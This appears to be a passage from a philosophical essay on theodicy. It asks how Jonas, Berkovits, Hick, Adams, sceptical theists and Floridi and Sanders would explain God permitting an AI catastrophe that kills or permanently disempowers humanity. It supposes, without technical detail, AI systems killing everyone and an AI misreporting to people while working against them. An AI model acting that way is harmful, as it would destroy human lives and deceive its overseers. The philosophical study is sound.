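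Even a harm that God permits only as a side effect must be justified by the good he is protecting. The encyclopedia gives the example of a general who loves his son but orders him to certain death to save a city from being sacked. In the laboratory case, what corresponds to the city is also lost, so whatever God was protecting would have to be somewhere other than earth.

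## The view that God has withdrawn from history

Augustine, Aquinas, Calvin and Molina assumed that God was governing history. After the Holocaust, two Jewish thinkers explained God's silence by saying that he had withdrawn from history. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the withdrawal was complete, so God could not have stopped the killing. Eliezer Berkovits, an Orthodox rabbi, thought that God could have stopped it but held back, and that there was a limit to how far he would let people go. Neither was writing about AI, but they disagree about whether anyone but humans could prevent humanity from destroying itself.

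### Jonas on a God who gave up his power

Jonas (1984), in *Der Gottesbegriff nach Auschwitz* ("The Concept of God after Auschwitz"), asked what kind of God could have let Auschwitz happen. He answered with a myth of his own invention. In this myth, for reasons nobody can know, God gave himself over in the beginning to the chance and risk of a changing world. He kept back no part of himself to steer events or guarantee their outcome. The world has since run by its own laws without outside help. God will receive his divinity back from history, altered and perhaps disfigured by what has happened there.

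Jonas took part of this view from the Kabbalah, a Jewish mystical tradition in which God contracts himself to make room for something else. Meir explains in *Post-Holocaust Theology* that in Jonas's version, good and evil entered the world with human beings, who have influenced God's fate ever since.

Jonas also argued that no being could be omnipotent. Absolute power would have no limits, but the mere existence of anything else would limit it, so a being with absolute power would have to be alone. It would then have nothing to act on, and Jonas thought that power with nothing to act on was no power at all, just as a force in physics needs something to resist it. Power can therefore exist only if more than one being has some.

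Clavier (2011), in *Hans Jonas' Feeble Theodicy*, replies that Jonas confuses two kinds of power. One is the ability to overcome the resistance of something that already exists, which needs an opponent. The other is the ability to bring things into existence, and a God who creates from nothing has no resistance to overcome. This seems right. Even the first kind doesn't disappear when there is nothing to use it on, since a weightlifter is still strong in an empty room.

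Jonas had another argument that doesn't depend on this one. He considered the milder view that God still has all his power but chooses not to use it, for the sake of the world's independence. Jonas thought a good God who had merely made himself such a rule would sometimes have broken it when the suffering was great enough. But no miracle saved the people in the camps, so Jonas concluded that God had not intervened because he was unable to.

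Jonas gives up more of God's omnipotence than Kushner does. Even a fairly weak God might be able to prevent an AI catastrophe by causing a hardware failure at the right moment, but Jonas's God cannot interfere with the physical world at all.

### What God would lose

Five years before the lecture, Jonas had published *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book about the ethics of modern technology. Its central rule is that we should act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Jonas thought people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. He also thought that when so much is at stake, we should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. A laboratory director who released a system that might well kill everyone, to beat a rival, would break Jonas's rule even if the system turned out to be harmless.

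The word "genuine" makes Jonas's rule apply to disempowerment as well as extinction. If AI systems kept people comfortable but left them no say in their future, human life would be permanent, but he could deny that it was genuine.

Jonas defended the rule without appealing to God, so an atheist can accept it, but it also fits Jonas's theology closely. *In the Horizon of the Powerless God* examines the rule in light of that theology and finds that, if events in the world are entirely in human hands, human beings alone are responsible for the future of life on the planet.

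On this view, God also has something at stake. If people built an AI system that killed everyone, God could not have stopped them, and he would be worse off. Any good that people had already done for God's cause would presumably still count. But unless some other creature could take over, nobody would be left to do more, and God would have to accept the result.

A believer who accepted this could not rely on God to deal with the danger. In that respect, Jonas's view is the opposite of Groves's confidence that Christ will intervene just in time. It also offers very little comfort. Clavier can hardly imagine hoping for salvation from "a tired or a retired God", and a God who cannot act in the world may be unable to help the dead either. *In the Horizon of the Powerless God* makes the related complaint that Jonas's God no longer has any real relationship with his world. Jonas would have disputed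 that, because he thought God cared about the world and suffered with it, but a God who can never reach the people he cares about has only a limited relationship with them.

### Whether the horrors matter to the argument

Clavier objects that Jonas's two arguments don't belong together. If omnipotence is a contradiction, there could be no omnipotent God even in a perfectly peaceful world, so Clavier asks why Jonas brings in horrors at all. Auschwitz would be irrelevant to whether God is omnipotent, and so would an AI catastrophe.

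Jonas can reasonably answer that showing God is not omnipotent does not show how much power he has. Clavier himself points out that a limited God might still be able to prevent the worst evils. A God who had to share power with his creatures might still have been able to block the railway line to Auschwitz, so Jonas needs the horrors to show that God could not do even that.

This answer makes the argument depend on the premise that God could have had no good reason to hold back. Jonas never defends this premise, as Clavier complains. Swinburne would reject it, since he thinks God did have a good reason. Anyone who agrees with Swinburne can accept every fact about the camps, or about a future catastrophe, and still believe that God could have stepped in.

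### The maker who walks away

Clavier's other main objection is that a God who withdraws is still responsible for what happens afterwards. He compares Jonas's God to a man who chooses to drink so much that he can no longer control anything, and to a sorcerer's apprentice who has lost control of his magic. Both are to blame for being unable to come to the rescue.

A different example shows more clearly how much blame is left. Suppose an engineer builds an enormous digging machine and gives it to a village. She destroys the only remote stop switch and moves abroad. A year later the villagers dig through a dam and drown the town below it. By then she could not have stopped them, but we would still blame her if she had known what they would do, or if she could easily have kept the switch.

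Jonas can say that the God of his myth knew what might happen, but not what would, and could not have kept the power to stop it. He thought a world could exist in its own right only if God gave up control of it, so God had to choose between making an uncontrolled world and making none.

That puts Jonas's God in a better position than the drunk, who could have stayed sober and still had a pleasant evening. He is more like parents, who know that in twenty years they will have no control over what their child does. If the child becomes a murderer, we don't usually call the parents murderers. But parents have years to teach the child not to kill, and they know that very few children turn out that badly. Jonas's God had no such years, and no earlier worlds from which to judge how likely this one was to turn out badly.

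Clavier is therefore right that God would remain responsible after withdrawing from history. But God would be responsible for having taken a risk, which is usually less serious than being responsible for each of the deaths. He would also need a good reason for having taken that risk when he created the world, so Jonas still faces the question that Swinburne tried to answer, whether free creatures are worth the danger they bring.

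It might also seem that God broke Jonas's own rule by gambling with humanity's existence. Jonas could answer that when God took the risk, there were no human beings to gamble with, and God had only himself to lose. AI developers who took a similar risk would be staking eight billion other people. (This doesn't entirely clear God, since the people he created are the ones who would die.)

Clavier also doubts that God could retire. If Aquinas was right that no creature could exist or act without God, the world would cease to exist once God stopped working. Jonas didn't agree with Aquinas, and he could reply that God gave up his power in order to create a world able to exist by itself.

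### Berkovits and the hiding of God's face

Berkovits accepted the view that Jonas had considered and rejected, that God keeps his power and restrains it. Marvin Fox reviewed Berkovits's book soon after it came out in 1973, in *Berkovits' Treatment of the Problem of Evil*. Fox reports that Berkovits thought it obscene to call the Holocaust a punishment. Berkovits called the Holocaust "injustice countenanced by God". Fox also reports that he rejected the theory that evil is only an absence of good.

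Berkovits described God's inaction with a biblical phrase, the Hiding of the Face. The Jewish Star's *Reconsidering 'Faith after The Holocaust'* quotes him as saying that the phrase has two unrelated meanings in the Bible. In the first, God hides his face from people in judgment for their sins. In the second, he hides it while people harm the innocent, and he seems to be asleep. Berkovits thought the Holocaust was of the second kind. An AI catastrophe would be too, at least for the many victims who had nothing to do with building the system.

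Berkovits explains God's silence by arguing that only a being who can do evil can do good, so God could not prevent people from doing evil without also preventing them from doing good. God therefore has to be patient with wrongdoers, which is terrible for everyone they hurt. "While God tolerates the sinner, He must abandon the victim", Berkovits wrote. His argument is close to the free-will defence, but he doesn't claim that it makes the victims' fate fair.

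The first chapter of Berkovits's *Faith after the Holocaust* argues that it may be more important to ask where man was than where God was. It cites a prewar opinion poll in which Americans opposed, by nearly ten to one, letting in more refugees. If God leaves history to human beings, those human beings include the bystanders. In an AI catastrophe, they would include governments that could have stopped a reckless company and didn't.

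He also thought that only people who had been in the camps had the right to accept or reject God because of them. Jonas's answer does badly by that standard. Rubenstein and Roth, in *The Silence of God*, describe a survey from the 1970s in which Reeve Robert Brenner asked Israeli survivors to choose among five statements about God and the destruction of the six million. About a quarter did not answer, almost all of them non-believers. Of the rest, 34% chose the statement that it is not for us to judge God's ways, 27% that it is inappropriate to blame God for what people do, and a quarter that nothing could excuse God. The least popular statement was closest to Jonas's view, that God had been unable to prevent it. People do not learn how much power God has by surviving a camp, but Jonas meant his lecture partly as an answer to the victims, and few survivors seem to have wanted that answer.

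### Whether the limit rests on argument or on faith

Berkovits held that God must be absent so that human beings can exist, but must also stay present so that they do not perish in a tragic absurdity of their own making. He concluded that evil would not triumph in the end. The danger he described could almost be an AI catastrophe, but it is not clear how much his conclusion promises. My Jewish Learning's *Berkovits & Cohen* takes it to mean that meaninglessness will not win the final victory. That is weaker than a promise of survival, since people's lives could have had meaning even if everyone later died. On the stronger reading, God will not let humanity destroy itself, and Berkovits agrees with believers who think that providence rules out extinction.

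One argument for the stronger reading is that God hides so that human beings can exist and act freely. If his hiding led to their extinction, it would defeat its own purpose, so the reason for hiding is also a reason to stop before that point. The same reasoning might apply to permanent disempowerment, because it would make little sense for God to leave history to people who no longer had any control over it.

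But Berkovits also thought that if God intervened to prevent evil, he would turn people into automatons. If that is true of every intervention, it is true of one that saves the species, and if it is not, God could have intervened at Auschwitz as well. Fox raises this objection using the Exodus, asking why God would take away Pharaoh's freedom to rescue the Israelites from Egypt but leave Hitler his. Berkovits's book says that God's miracles happen outside history, but Fox finds this insufficient because he cannot see how a whole people's escape from slavery could be outside history.

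Meir describes another answer, David Birnbaum's view that God withdraws gradually, as a parent does from a growing child. That would explain why God acted in Egypt and not in the Holocaust. But it would also give people more reason to worry about AI, because God would be furthest away just when people had become powerful enough to destroy themselves.

Berkovits's main evidence that God is still present is the survival of the Jewish people, which Fox calls the strongest ground Berkovits offers for faith. Berkovits thought that a people with so little power should, by every ordinary rule, have disappeared long ago. If God will always preserve the Jews, then some human beings will always survive. But other small and powerless peoples have also lasted a long time, and looking only at surviving peoples leaves out those that died out. Even if the Jews' survival until now were miraculous, it would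 not show that God will prevent a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

Berkovits did not really base his confidence on the evidence. In his preface he says he worked out the book's main thesis in the weeks before the Six-Day War of 1967 and finished it during the fighting, when he feared a second Holocaust that would have been final for Jews everywhere. He wrote that God "can do without His Temple; He cannot do without Israel". He knew that the prophet Jeremiah had condemned people for trusting the Temple to keep them safe, but says he never had to ask whether his own faith was the same kind of mistake. He says it would have been a betrayal to wait to see how the war ended before writing.

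So the limit rests on faith, and Berkovits would probably have accepted this. According to Fox, he thought it impossible in principle to prove that God is good and just. People who share his faith have a reason to expect that God will not let AI end humanity. Others have only the argument from God's purpose in hiding, which is hard to rely on given Berkovits's own account of why God did nothing at Auschwitz.

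## The view that its justification lies beyond history or beyond our knowledge

Berkovits trusted God to step in before human beings destroyed themselves. Other believers think God might not, and can find no good on earth great enough to explain why. They can still say that the catastrophe is justified by something in a life after death, or that God has a reason humans are in no position to know. Some critics and some religious thinkers object to both answers because they think it is wrong to justify such a catastrophe at all.

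### Hick on soul-making

The British philosopher John Hick thought that God made people unfinished. In *John Hick on soul-making*, an extract from his work, he takes this idea from Irenaeus, an early Church Father, who taught that human beings already exist in God's image but have not yet grown into God's likeness. Growing into that likeness is harder because people have to do it freely, and Hick thought that a world with "rough edges" was the right place for it.

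According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *John Hick*, Hick compared people to children who have to grow up, not to pets whose owner only wants them to be comfortable. He thought goodness built up slowly through moral effort was valuable enough to justify the long and painful process. He also thought God keeps at an "epistemic distance", meaning that God's existence is not obvious and people are free to live as if the natural world were all there is.

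Extinction would end this process on earth and kill billions of people partway through it, including babies who had barely begun. But Hick already had to explain what happens to people who die before completing the process, because nearly everyone does. He answered that growth continues after death. He suggested that life on earth may be the first of several lives, each in a new world and each ending in its own death, until everyone is perfect.

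Hick (1966), in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, insists that every life must be perfected in the end, because a wasted life would mean that God was either not perfectly loving or not fully in control. He expects everyone to share a good that never ends, and he holds that this infinite good would make any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile. He does not think of heaven as compensation, with the most bliss going to those who suffered most.

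On this view, extinction would not permanently stop anyone's growth. Eight billion people would move on to the next world together instead of over a century. But if people can finish growing in other worlds, they could presumably have started there, and God could have picked a world where nobody was able to build a machine that killed everyone. If earthly life offers something the later worlds don't, extinction means nobody will ever have it again.

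Earth might offer an epistemic distance from God that an afterlife would not. People who died in an AI catastrophe and woke up somewhere else would know that death was not the end, and they would find it harder to live as if there were no God. Hick thought that if Christianity is true, life after death will confirm it. He also guessed that the first stage after death would be dreamlike and shaped by the person's expectations, so the uncertainty might last for a while. If people need this uncertainty to grow, they need earth, and Hick would have to explain why God would let anyone empty it.

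Permanent disempowerment might leave people living much like the pets in Hick's comparison. Jealousy and grief would still give them some chance to grow, but generation after generation would live in a world that no longer did much to serve God's purpose for it.

Hick also asks whether memories of earth would spoil heaven, quoting the writer Léon Bloy's remark that suffering passes but having suffered never does. He suggests that universal forgiveness might transform the memories, or that the journey might be so long that people eventually forget their earthly lives. If they forgot after human extinction, nobody but God would remember human history. Forgiveness would be better, but it would require eight billion people to forgive the staff of the laboratory that killed them.

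### Adams on defeating horrors

Marilyn McCord Adams argues in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* that God would do more than give a life a happy ending. A happy ending can leave the worst parts of a life just as bad as they were. She defines a *horrendous evil* as one that gives us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who suffers it or does it could be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation, the explosion of nuclear bombs over populated areas, and accidentally killing the people one loves best.

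An AI catastrophe could contain many such evils. Parents who watched their children starve would suffer one, and so would an engineer who had released the system in good faith and lived to see what it did. But dying painlessly in one's sleep after a happy life gives nobody a reason to doubt that the life was worth living, so by this definition an instant extinction might contain fewer such evils than an ordinary war.

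Adams distinguishes God's goodness in producing a good world from God's goodness to each person in it, and thinks the usual theodicies deal only with the first. She imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child, and asks whether it would console him to learn that the accident was a side effect of God's getting the best available balance of moral good over moral evil. That explanation would be no more consoling to an engineer who helped build an AI that caused a catastrophe.

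She also borrows the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's distinction between *balancing off* an evil and *defeating* it. A pleasant evening can balance off a dull afternoon, but the afternoon is still dull. Defeat requires the evil to be part of a larger good whole, as an ugly patch of colour can be part of a beautiful painting.

Adams thinks that seeing God face to face is a good on a different scale from anything on earth, so it would outweigh any horror. But she also expects God to defeat horrors, by making them part of the victim's relationship with God. Victims might find that their pain had let them share in Christ's. God might thank them for it, as in a vision that the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich had. Or the suffering might turn out to have been a dim glimpse of God's inner life, in which case they would no longer wish it away. Adams insists that the horror would still have been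 horrible and unjust, and she doesn't claim to know why God permitted it. She compares the victim to a two-year-old who needs heart surgery. He cannot understand why his mother allows it, but he knows that she loves him because she stays with him.

If Adams is right, God could give every victim of an AI catastrophe a life that was good on the whole. But this may not repair the loss of the species. The victims would bear some of that loss. For example, a scientist who had spent thirty years on a treatment for people not yet born would have that work made useless, and God could defeat that loss along with the scientist's others. But the loss of the human future does not happen to anyone in particular, so there is no life in which God could defeat it.

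Anyone who thinks the universe would be better with a human future in it will see its loss as a further evil, and on Adams's own distinction, God's goodness to individuals would not make up for it. To defeat this evil, God would have to make human history good as a whole partly because of how it ended. *Hamlet* is no worse for ending with most of its characters dead, and in Adams's view people who die will live again, as the actors get up after the play. But the deaths in *Hamlet* complete the story, while a fire that burned down the theatre during the second act would cut it short. We don't know how far through its story humanity is, but a catastrophe caused by a laboratory's rush to beat a rival seems more likely to cut that story short than to complete it.

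### Reasons that nobody can see

Adams agrees with Plantinga that we cannot even imagine a plausible reason for God to permit horrors. *Sceptical theists* say that this is not much evidence against God. Their target is Rowe's inference from our failure to find a good enough reason to the conclusion that there probably isn't one. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra called it a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect too small to see easily. The reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out in several versions, runs roughly as follows:

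1. Not seeing something is good evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it if it were.
2. If God had a reason for permitting an evil, we might well not see it.
3. So not seeing a reason is little evidence that there is none.

The encyclopedia illustrates the first step with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it is free of germs. The usual argument for the second step is that we understand God's plans about as well as a baby understands its parents' plans. Michael Bergmann makes a related argument that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of, or the connections between them, are representative of all there are. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros should not generalise about all hot peppers.

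Extinction seems to suit this argument well. Nobody has experienced what follows the end of a species like ours, or knows what it would mean for the rest of the universe. Even if God were pursuing a familiar good, we might not see how extinction served it, just as a beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't see why she gave up her queen.

But the argument would work equally well for any evil, however great. In *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, Maitzen quotes Rowe's complaint that even if human life were nothing but agony from birth to death, sceptical theists would still have to say we could not infer that God probably does not exist.

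Sceptical theism also gives believers less right to be sure of the afterlife that Hick and Adams hope will make up for the catastrophe. In many religions, people know about a blissful afterlife only because God has told them. But if God might have unknown reasons for letting everyone die, God might also have unknown reasons for telling people something false.

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that advanced AI would not solve this mystery for us, even if it understood the world much better than we do and could work out whether a terrible event was necessary for some greater good. The paper's reason is that any AI capable of this would probably be as opaque to us as the world God made, which would leave us with two alien intelligences to understand instead of one.

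Most drivers trust satellite navigation without understanding how it works, but they can check whether it got them to the right street. Nobody could check an AI's report of God's reasons in that way. And if the AI reported that God had a good reason to let AI systems kill everyone, people would be right to wonder whether it was working against them.

The article also argues that for evils to be defeated, we would need a *relational* understanding of why God permitted them, and that this seems out of reach even for our post-human descendants. Adams would disagree, because she thinks closeness to God could defeat a horror even if the victim never learned why God permitted it.

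### Whether sceptical theists would have to prevent it

Suppose that on the night before the release, a researcher discovers that the system will kill everyone. She can stop it by pulling out a cable. She can't think of any good that would come of letting it run, but as a sceptical theist she believes that her failure to think of one is little evidence that none exists. In *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy restate their argument that ordinary moral reasoning depends on the kind of inference sceptical theists reject. If they are right, her sceptical theism leaves it unclear why she should pull out the cable.

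Maitzen compares believers like the researcher to a tribesman who walks into a jungle hospital and finds his wife lying motionless and a stranger about to cut her open. The tribesman has heard that strangely dressed magicians save dying people by cutting them open, and he would not expect to recognise one. Maitzen thinks he is permitted to attack the surgeon but has no duty to. Similarly, the researcher would be permitted to pull out the cable, but she would do nothing wrong by going home instead.

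The natural reply is that people must act on the reasons they have. The researcher has a strong reason to pull out the cable, because eight billion people would otherwise die. Letting the system run might serve some unknown good, but so might stopping it, and she has no idea which is more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out, and she still has her reason to save the lives. The tribesman is in a different position, because he has heard something specific about people who look like this surgeon. The researcher believes that God would have a good reason for permitting the deaths, but she also believes this about the rescue, so her belief doesn't favor either choice.

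A critic may object that if unknown goods cancel out when the researcher decides what to do, they may also cancel out when she asks what God would do. She could then conclude that God probably has no good reason to let everyone die, which is Rowe's inference again. But choosing well does not require that much confidence. Suppose you may keep one of two sealed boxes and know nothing about what is in either, but one has a £10 note taped to its lid. You should take that one, though you have hardly any reason to be confident that it is worth more in total. Likewise, the eight billion lives give the researcher enough reason to save them, though she has hardly any reason to be confident that doing so is better overall.

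This seems to meet the objection about what she should do, but she then has to say that she was right to save humanity and that she has very little idea whether it was for the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sceptical theists accept this, because nobody knows all the consequences of any action.

Bergmann and Michael Rea offer a different reply, that believers can rely on God's commands even if they know little about God's reasons. Maitzen answers that believers use their own moral judgment to decide which commands count. Leviticus forbids clothes that mix linen with wool, for example, but he suspects that Bergmann and Rea ignore this rule. He adds that the command to love your neighbour doesn't specify whether you must use force to stop somebody else from harming him. Most believers would say that it obviously covers saving everyone on earth, but Maitzen argues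 that to find this obvious they need some confidence about what God cares about, and sceptical theists say we have little.

*A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists* (Tomaszewski 2017) draws on Peter Geach's argument that "good" is an attributive adjective, meaning that what makes something good depends on what kind of thing it is. For example, sharpness makes a knife good but not a pillow. If the same holds for persons, what makes a human being good may be quite different from what makes God good, and the researcher can know what a good human being would do without knowing God's reasons.

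Sceptical theists can also say that God's *permitting* an evil may serve a good even if the evil itself does not. When a parent lets a child decide whether to do her homework, the child benefits from making the decision, not from the bad mark that may follow. If God's unknown reason is like this, the researcher can pull out the cable without losing the good. This is perhaps the most helpful reply for a catastrophe that people would bring on themselves, though it makes God's reason much less mysterious and brings it close to Swinburne's.

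Another of Maitzen's arguments counts more against Hick and Adams. We don't feel obliged to protect children from painful rabies vaccinations, because we are confident that the pain is for their good. If the researcher is sure that God will make things turn out well for everyone the system kills, she might feel less obliged to stop it. Hick could reply that stopping it is the sort of choice that helps people grow. Parents who believe in heaven still pull their children out of the road, and Riedener's drivers still check their brakes.

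### The refusal to justify it

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about adults who tortured children. He imagines the end of time, when a mother embraces the man who threw her child to the dogs, and mother, child and killer praise God's justice together. Ivan accepts that everything may then make sense, but he "most respectfully" returns his ticket of admission because he thinks it isn't worth the children's suffering.

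Watts (2024) points out in *The Ethical Problem of Evil* that Ivan is willing to grant the theodicist any explanation. He objects that it would be wrong for *him* to hope for a happy ending, or benefit from one, after a child had suffered like that, so a better theodicy would not change his mind. The scene Ivan imagines is close to the universal forgiveness that Hick hoped for.

*Evil and the Limits of Theology* describes Adams's work as perhaps the most thorough development of this kind of objection. She agrees with Ivan that no harmony of the whole could make up for what happened to the child, but she thinks God could make the child's own life good. *On Letting Go of Theodicy* reports that she also agreed with D. Z. Phillips, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, that treating horrors as means to some greater good is a moral failure.

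Phillips thought believers should give up theodicy altogether. As Watts explains, he held that they are under an illusion when they treat evil as a philosophical problem that needs a solution. On a view like his, the real difficulties are practical and pastoral. After a near miss with AI, a priest who shared this view would comfort the bereaved without trying to explain why God had let it happen.

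Watts doesn't think believers can escape so easily, because they still pray. He sets out what he calls the Ethical Argument from evil:

1. Religious devotion necessarily involves practices that express attitudes such as thankfulness, hope and trust in providence.
2. In the face of horrendous evils, anyone who expresses these attitudes fails to acknowledge the evil as they should.
3. So religious devotion necessarily involves such failures.

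The argument is about how believers live, not whether God exists. Watts's main example comes from Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz. An old man called Kuhn thanks God aloud that the guards have not chosen him for the gas chamber. Beppo, who is twenty and will go there in two days, lies in the next bunk. Levi writes that if he were God, he would spit at Kuhn's prayer. Watts suggests that Levi faulted Kuhn for wishful self-deception and pious self-absorption.

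After extinction, nobody on earth would be left to pray like Kuhn. But if an AI system killed everyone in one country before it failed, many people elsewhere would thank God for their survival. Watts finds a possible defence of such prayers in Kierkegaard, who thought that believers could thank God in all circumstances without denying that a wrong was wrong. They would not be thanking God for being luckier than others, and in giving thanks they would remember that the victims were their equals. Watts leaves open whether anyone can feel thankful in this way.

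### Justifying a catastrophe in advance

People usually write theodicies after the evil they try to justify. Nobody on earth could do that after human extinction, so anyone who wants to justify the extinction has to do so while the people it would kill are still alive. In one way this is less offensive than explaining the Holocaust, because it does not explain away suffering that anyone has gone through.

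In other ways it seems worse. An explanation of why God might let an AI system kill everyone could make people slightly readier to build one, whereas explaining the Lisbon earthquake afterwards could not have caused it. Watts quotes the theologian Kenneth Surin's charge that theodicists who obscure particular evils help support a politics that ignores cruelty. *Participatory Theodicy*, an essay on a Christian transhumanist blog, proposes that any account of evil is suspect if it does not increase responsibility, compassion or action. Offering a justification before the harm happens can also be tactless. A surgeon might tell a widow that the hospital had learned something from her husband's death, but should not tell the husband before the operation that the hospital would learn something if he died.

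A theodicist can answer that explaining why God might permit something does not give anyone else permission to do it. A lawyer who explains why the police can't lock a man up before he has committed a crime is not defending the crime. Swinburne thinks that people must fight hard against the evils that God has a right to allow. It would also be unfair for critics to argue that a good God could not permit extinction and then call any reply indecent. Watts notes that van Inwagen considered and rejected this way of ruling out every reply in advance.

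This is a good answer to the charge that all theodicy is immoral, but a theodicy may still be dangerous if someone who believed it might not pull out the cable. The researcher can pull it out with a clear conscience if she thinks that God has left the decision to human beings, but if she thinks that God needs humanity to die for some greater good, she has to wonder whether pulling it out would prevent that good.

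None of this would satisfy Ivan, who would return his ticket even if the theodicy were true. The theodicist can reply that he has no right to refuse on anyone else's behalf. If Adams is right, the children he is protesting for will one day be glad of their lives, and they may not want him to refuse his ticket for their sake.

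## Whether it would be moral evil, natural evil or a third kind

Human freedom can explain an evil only if the evil is somebody's doing. Plantinga's free will defence covers a murder easily, because a murderer chooses to kill, but nobody chooses an earthquake. If an AI catastrophe were more like an earthquake than a murder, believers would need another explanation, and most of them find natural evil harder to explain.

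### Lisbon and Earthquake Country

An earthquake and tsunami destroyed much of Lisbon on 1 November 1755 and started a famous argument about where to draw the line between moral and natural evil. Rodriguez-Pereyra's *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism* gives a modern estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 dead, though some people at the time believed it was about 100,000. Voltaire wrote a poem against the philosophers who said all was well. He asked whether the universe would have been worse if it had not swallowed Lisbon, and whether God could have put us here without lighting volcanoes under our feet.

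Rousseau answered him the following August in *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, pointing out that nature did not gather twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in one place. He thought that if people had lived further apart in lighter houses, fewer would have died, and perhaps none. Many who could have fled at the first shock stayed for their clothes, papers or money. In the French text, in *Lettres sur divers sujets de philosophie, de morale et politique*, he also mocks Voltaire for wishing that the earthquake had happened in a desert. He asks whether nature ought to obey our laws, so that we could forbid an earthquake anywhere by building a city there.

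Rousseau shows that people contributed to the disaster, but not that they were to blame for it. A family who rented rooms on the fifth floor had not planned the city, and nobody could have told them that an earthquake was coming.

Van Inwagen imagines a world in which all earthquakes happen in one region, Earthquake Country. Nobody lives there because everybody knows about the earthquakes. Then prospectors find gold on its borders. People who are by no means poor move in to get rich, and many bring their families. Some do get rich, but earthquakes kill or maim many others. Van Inwagen uses the story to argue that the evil of an earthquake lies in the suffering and death, not in the shaking. Human choices can be the source of the deaths even when they play no part in causing the earthquake.

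AI developers who knew the danger would be much like these prospectors, and the rest of humanity like the children they brought along. If anything, humans would more clearly be the cause in the AI case, because the earthquakes would have happened without the prospectors, but a fatal AI system would not exist unless somebody built it.

Van Inwagen also tells what he calls a "just-so story" about real earthquakes. Before human beings turned away from God, perhaps they could tell well in advance where an earthquake would strike. They lost this ability when they turned away, as a child who grows up in the wild loses the ability to learn a language. In this story, even an unforeseen earthquake kills people because of a human choice, and the same could be true of a flaw that careful engineers failed to notice. But if every evil results from that first rebellion, we can call an AI catastrophe a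 moral evil without implying that anyone now alive did wrong.

### How technology turns natural evil into moral evil

Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, argue that the line between moral and natural evil moves over time. They define natural evil as whatever people do not start and cannot prevent, defuse or control. As technology makes more harms preventable, fewer harms count as natural evil. Our ancestors could do little about floods and famines. Floridi and Sanders say that most of the ten plagues of Egypt would count as moral evils today because they would result from negligence, and so would a future death from smallpox.

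They suggest that this could help theists, who may need to explain only moral evil if all natural evil can become moral evil. They think a theodicy based on freedom is more defensible for moral evil. This seems too generous, because a vaccine does nothing for people who died before anyone invented it. Their deaths were nobody's fault and still need an explanation.

The principle behind the argument also has an awkward consequence that Floridi and Sanders do not draw. If people become responsible for harms as they gain the power to prevent them, a God who could always have prevented smallpox was always responsible for it. To avoid this, a theist has to say that power alone does not create responsibility. Aquinas took this position when he said that God, unlike a ship's pilot, has no duty to steer.

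An AI catastrophe could not be a natural evil on Floridi and Sanders's definition, since people would have started it. But it would be an exception to the trend they describe, because technology usually brings harms under human control and here it would have produced one that nobody could control. They think harms of this sort need a category of their own.

### The case for artificial evil

One of their examples is a computerised monitor that restarts during an operation because its software is not fully compatible with other programs, which puts the patient at greater risk. Another is a patient who dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. Nature did not cause these events, and it is not obvious that any person did. They say that calling such events bad luck or technical incidents is only admitting ignorance.

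They define an agent very broadly, as anything that starts a change in its surroundings. An agent is artificial if it depends on human beings for its existence, at least at first. It is autonomous if it has some control over what it does and pursues its own goals without anyone directing it. This gives four kinds of agent:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | a person, an animal, an angel, a god | a robot, an expert system, a computer virus |
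| **Not autonomous** | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil is harm from a natural, autonomous agent that is responsible for what it does. Natural evil is harm from things like floods, or from a natural agent that is not responsible, such as a healthy person who spreads a disease without knowing it. Artificial evil is harm from any artificial agent.

One objection is that artificial evil is just a form of moral evil, because people are responsible for what they make. Floridi and Sanders take this seriously, since people blame God for natural evil on the same grounds. They accept the objection for artificial agents that are not autonomous. Pollution, for example, depends directly on what people do, so people are accountable for it.

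They reply that we should compare the makers of autonomous agents to parents, not to God as creator of the universe. Parents may deserve some blame for what their child does, but we do not normally hold them guilty of the child's crimes. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were, on their account, likewise only indirectly responsible for its win, because the machine had learnt from huge numbers of games and the programmers could not explain in chess terms how it played.

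This is a good reply if the child has grown up. The parents of a forty-year-old murderer did not design his character, and they had no right to lock him up. But AI developers decide how to train a system, and they can test it and refuse to release it. They are more like parents who leave a four-year-old alone with a loaded gun, and the child's innocence makes those parents more blameworthy. Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to pets, which can do great harm but cannot be morally responsible for it. That comparison helps the objector too, because we blame the owner when a dog that is known to bite attacks a child.

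A system's autonomy does not excuse its makers if they were careless. The third category is more useful for harm that happens even though nobody was careless. Floridi and Sanders think there can be evil for which no one is to blame, and they mention Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were.

Permanent human disempowerment might not require a third category of evil. If people lost control slowly, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, much of the harm would come from markets and governments, which, like traffic and inflation, result from many people's actions. Floridi and Sanders would presumably call that harm moral evil, although so many people would share responsibility that it would be hard to attribute to anyone in particular.

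### Whether God could respect a machine's freedom

In *A new problem of evil?*, Aslantatar (2025) brings artificial evil into the philosophy of religion. Aslantatar presents it as a combination of moral and natural evil, because harm from AI comes from systems that people design but can arise without anyone intending it. Aslantatar then asks whether AI autonomy might be justified even if it leads to harm, as defenders of free will say human freedom is justified.

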